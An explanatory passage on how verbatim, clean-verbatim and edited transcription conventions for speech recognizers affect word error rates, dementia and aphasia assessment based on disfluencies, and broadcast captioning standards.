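Clinicians who test for dementia or aphasia often ask a patient to name objects or describe a picture. Someone who has trouble finding words may pause, say "um", start again or talk around the missing word. Healthy people do these things too, so clinicians are interested in how often and where they happen. A plain word-for-word transcript preserves part of this information.

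Suppose a patient is looking at a picture of a kettle.

| Convention | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Verbatim (12 words) | that's a um a a thing for um boiling water a kettle |
| Clean verbatim (8 words) | that's a thing for boiling water a kettle |
| Edited (3 words) | that's a kettle |

The clean version still shows that the patient described the kettle before naming it, but it omits the two fillers and the repeated "a". The edited version looks like an immediate correct answer. If a hospital had tested recognizers against clean references, one that produced the clean version would have a WER of 0%, compared with 33% against the verbatim reference. A recognizer that kept every hesitation but wrote "cattle" for "kettle" would have a WER of only 8% against the verbatim reference, and a therapist could easily correct the mistake.

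Even the verbatim line doesn't show how long the patient took. To detect a three-second silence before "kettle", a therapist would need the recording or each word's start and end times, which many recognizers can supply. With clean output, though, a three-second gap might be silence, a long "um" or two abandoned attempts at the word. A long gap isn't necessarily a symptom, since the students in Smith and Clark's experiment also answered slowly after an "um".

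The effect could be worse if a program did the assessment. It might, for example, flag anyone who produces more than 6 fillers per 100 words, a limit its developers set using verbatim transcripts. It would then flag a patient with 9 per 100 if the transcript came from a verbatim recognizer, but not if it came from a clean one, whose output has no fillers. Developers could avoid this by using output from the clinic's intended recognizer to set the limit. If that recognizer is clean, they would have to leave fillers out of the assessment, and the program might detect fewer patients.

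Wagner and colleagues found that the original Whisper left out most English disfluencies, although the speakers were not patients taking a dementia test. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, recognizers for medical conversation also missed nearly every "mm-hm" that carried clinical information. Neither result shows that a patient received a wrong diagnosis, and a therapist who listens to the recording would still hear the hesitations.

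### Captions

Captions have to fit on a screen and stay there long enough to read. Suppose a guest on a talk show speaks at 180 words a minute, a broadcaster allows 160, and 8% of the guest's words are disfluent. A clean-verbatim caption would have about 166 words a minute, so the caption writer would only have to cut another six. Dropping disfluencies therefore makes most of the necessary cuts, and heavier editing is needed only when people talk very fast. This fits Rev's report that readers prefer lightly cleaned captions.

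Some deaf viewers object to any editing beyond that. Hearing viewers get a speaker's exact words and can judge the hesitation before an awkward answer, but viewers who rely on edited captions get only what an editor thought was important. Viewers who lip-read or have some hearing may also notice that the captions don't match the speech.

The caption standards that the US Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2014 require captions to match the spoken words, and allow paraphrase only where there isn't enough time. They also call for information that a plain verbatim transcript would leave out, such as who is speaking and how an audience reacts.

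Verbatim and clean-verbatim captions can each be justified within the same broadcast. In a news report, removing the presenter's "um" gives viewers more time to read the rest. In an interview with a politician, clean verbatim reduces "I, I did not, I don't recall that" to "I don't recall that". This caption follows the convention correctly but omits the politician's abandoned denial.

Human captions have long differed from the speech they represent. In a test of searching recorded news around 2000, closed captions served as the human transcripts, and NIST reported that they had a WER of 10.3%. NIST also warned that recognition scores from this test were not directly comparable with those from its main news benchmark, partly because of transcript quality.

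The 10.3% figure does not separate deliberate cuts from mistakes, so it shows that captions differed from speech but not that the differences harmed viewers. It is also far too old to describe today's captions. Some captions, such as the Norwegian television subtitles, condense speech much more heavily.

A broadcaster that uses its own condensed captions as references tends to pick a recognizer that condenses speech in the same way. If the broadcaster later has to provide verbatim captions, a recognizer that scored lower may work better.
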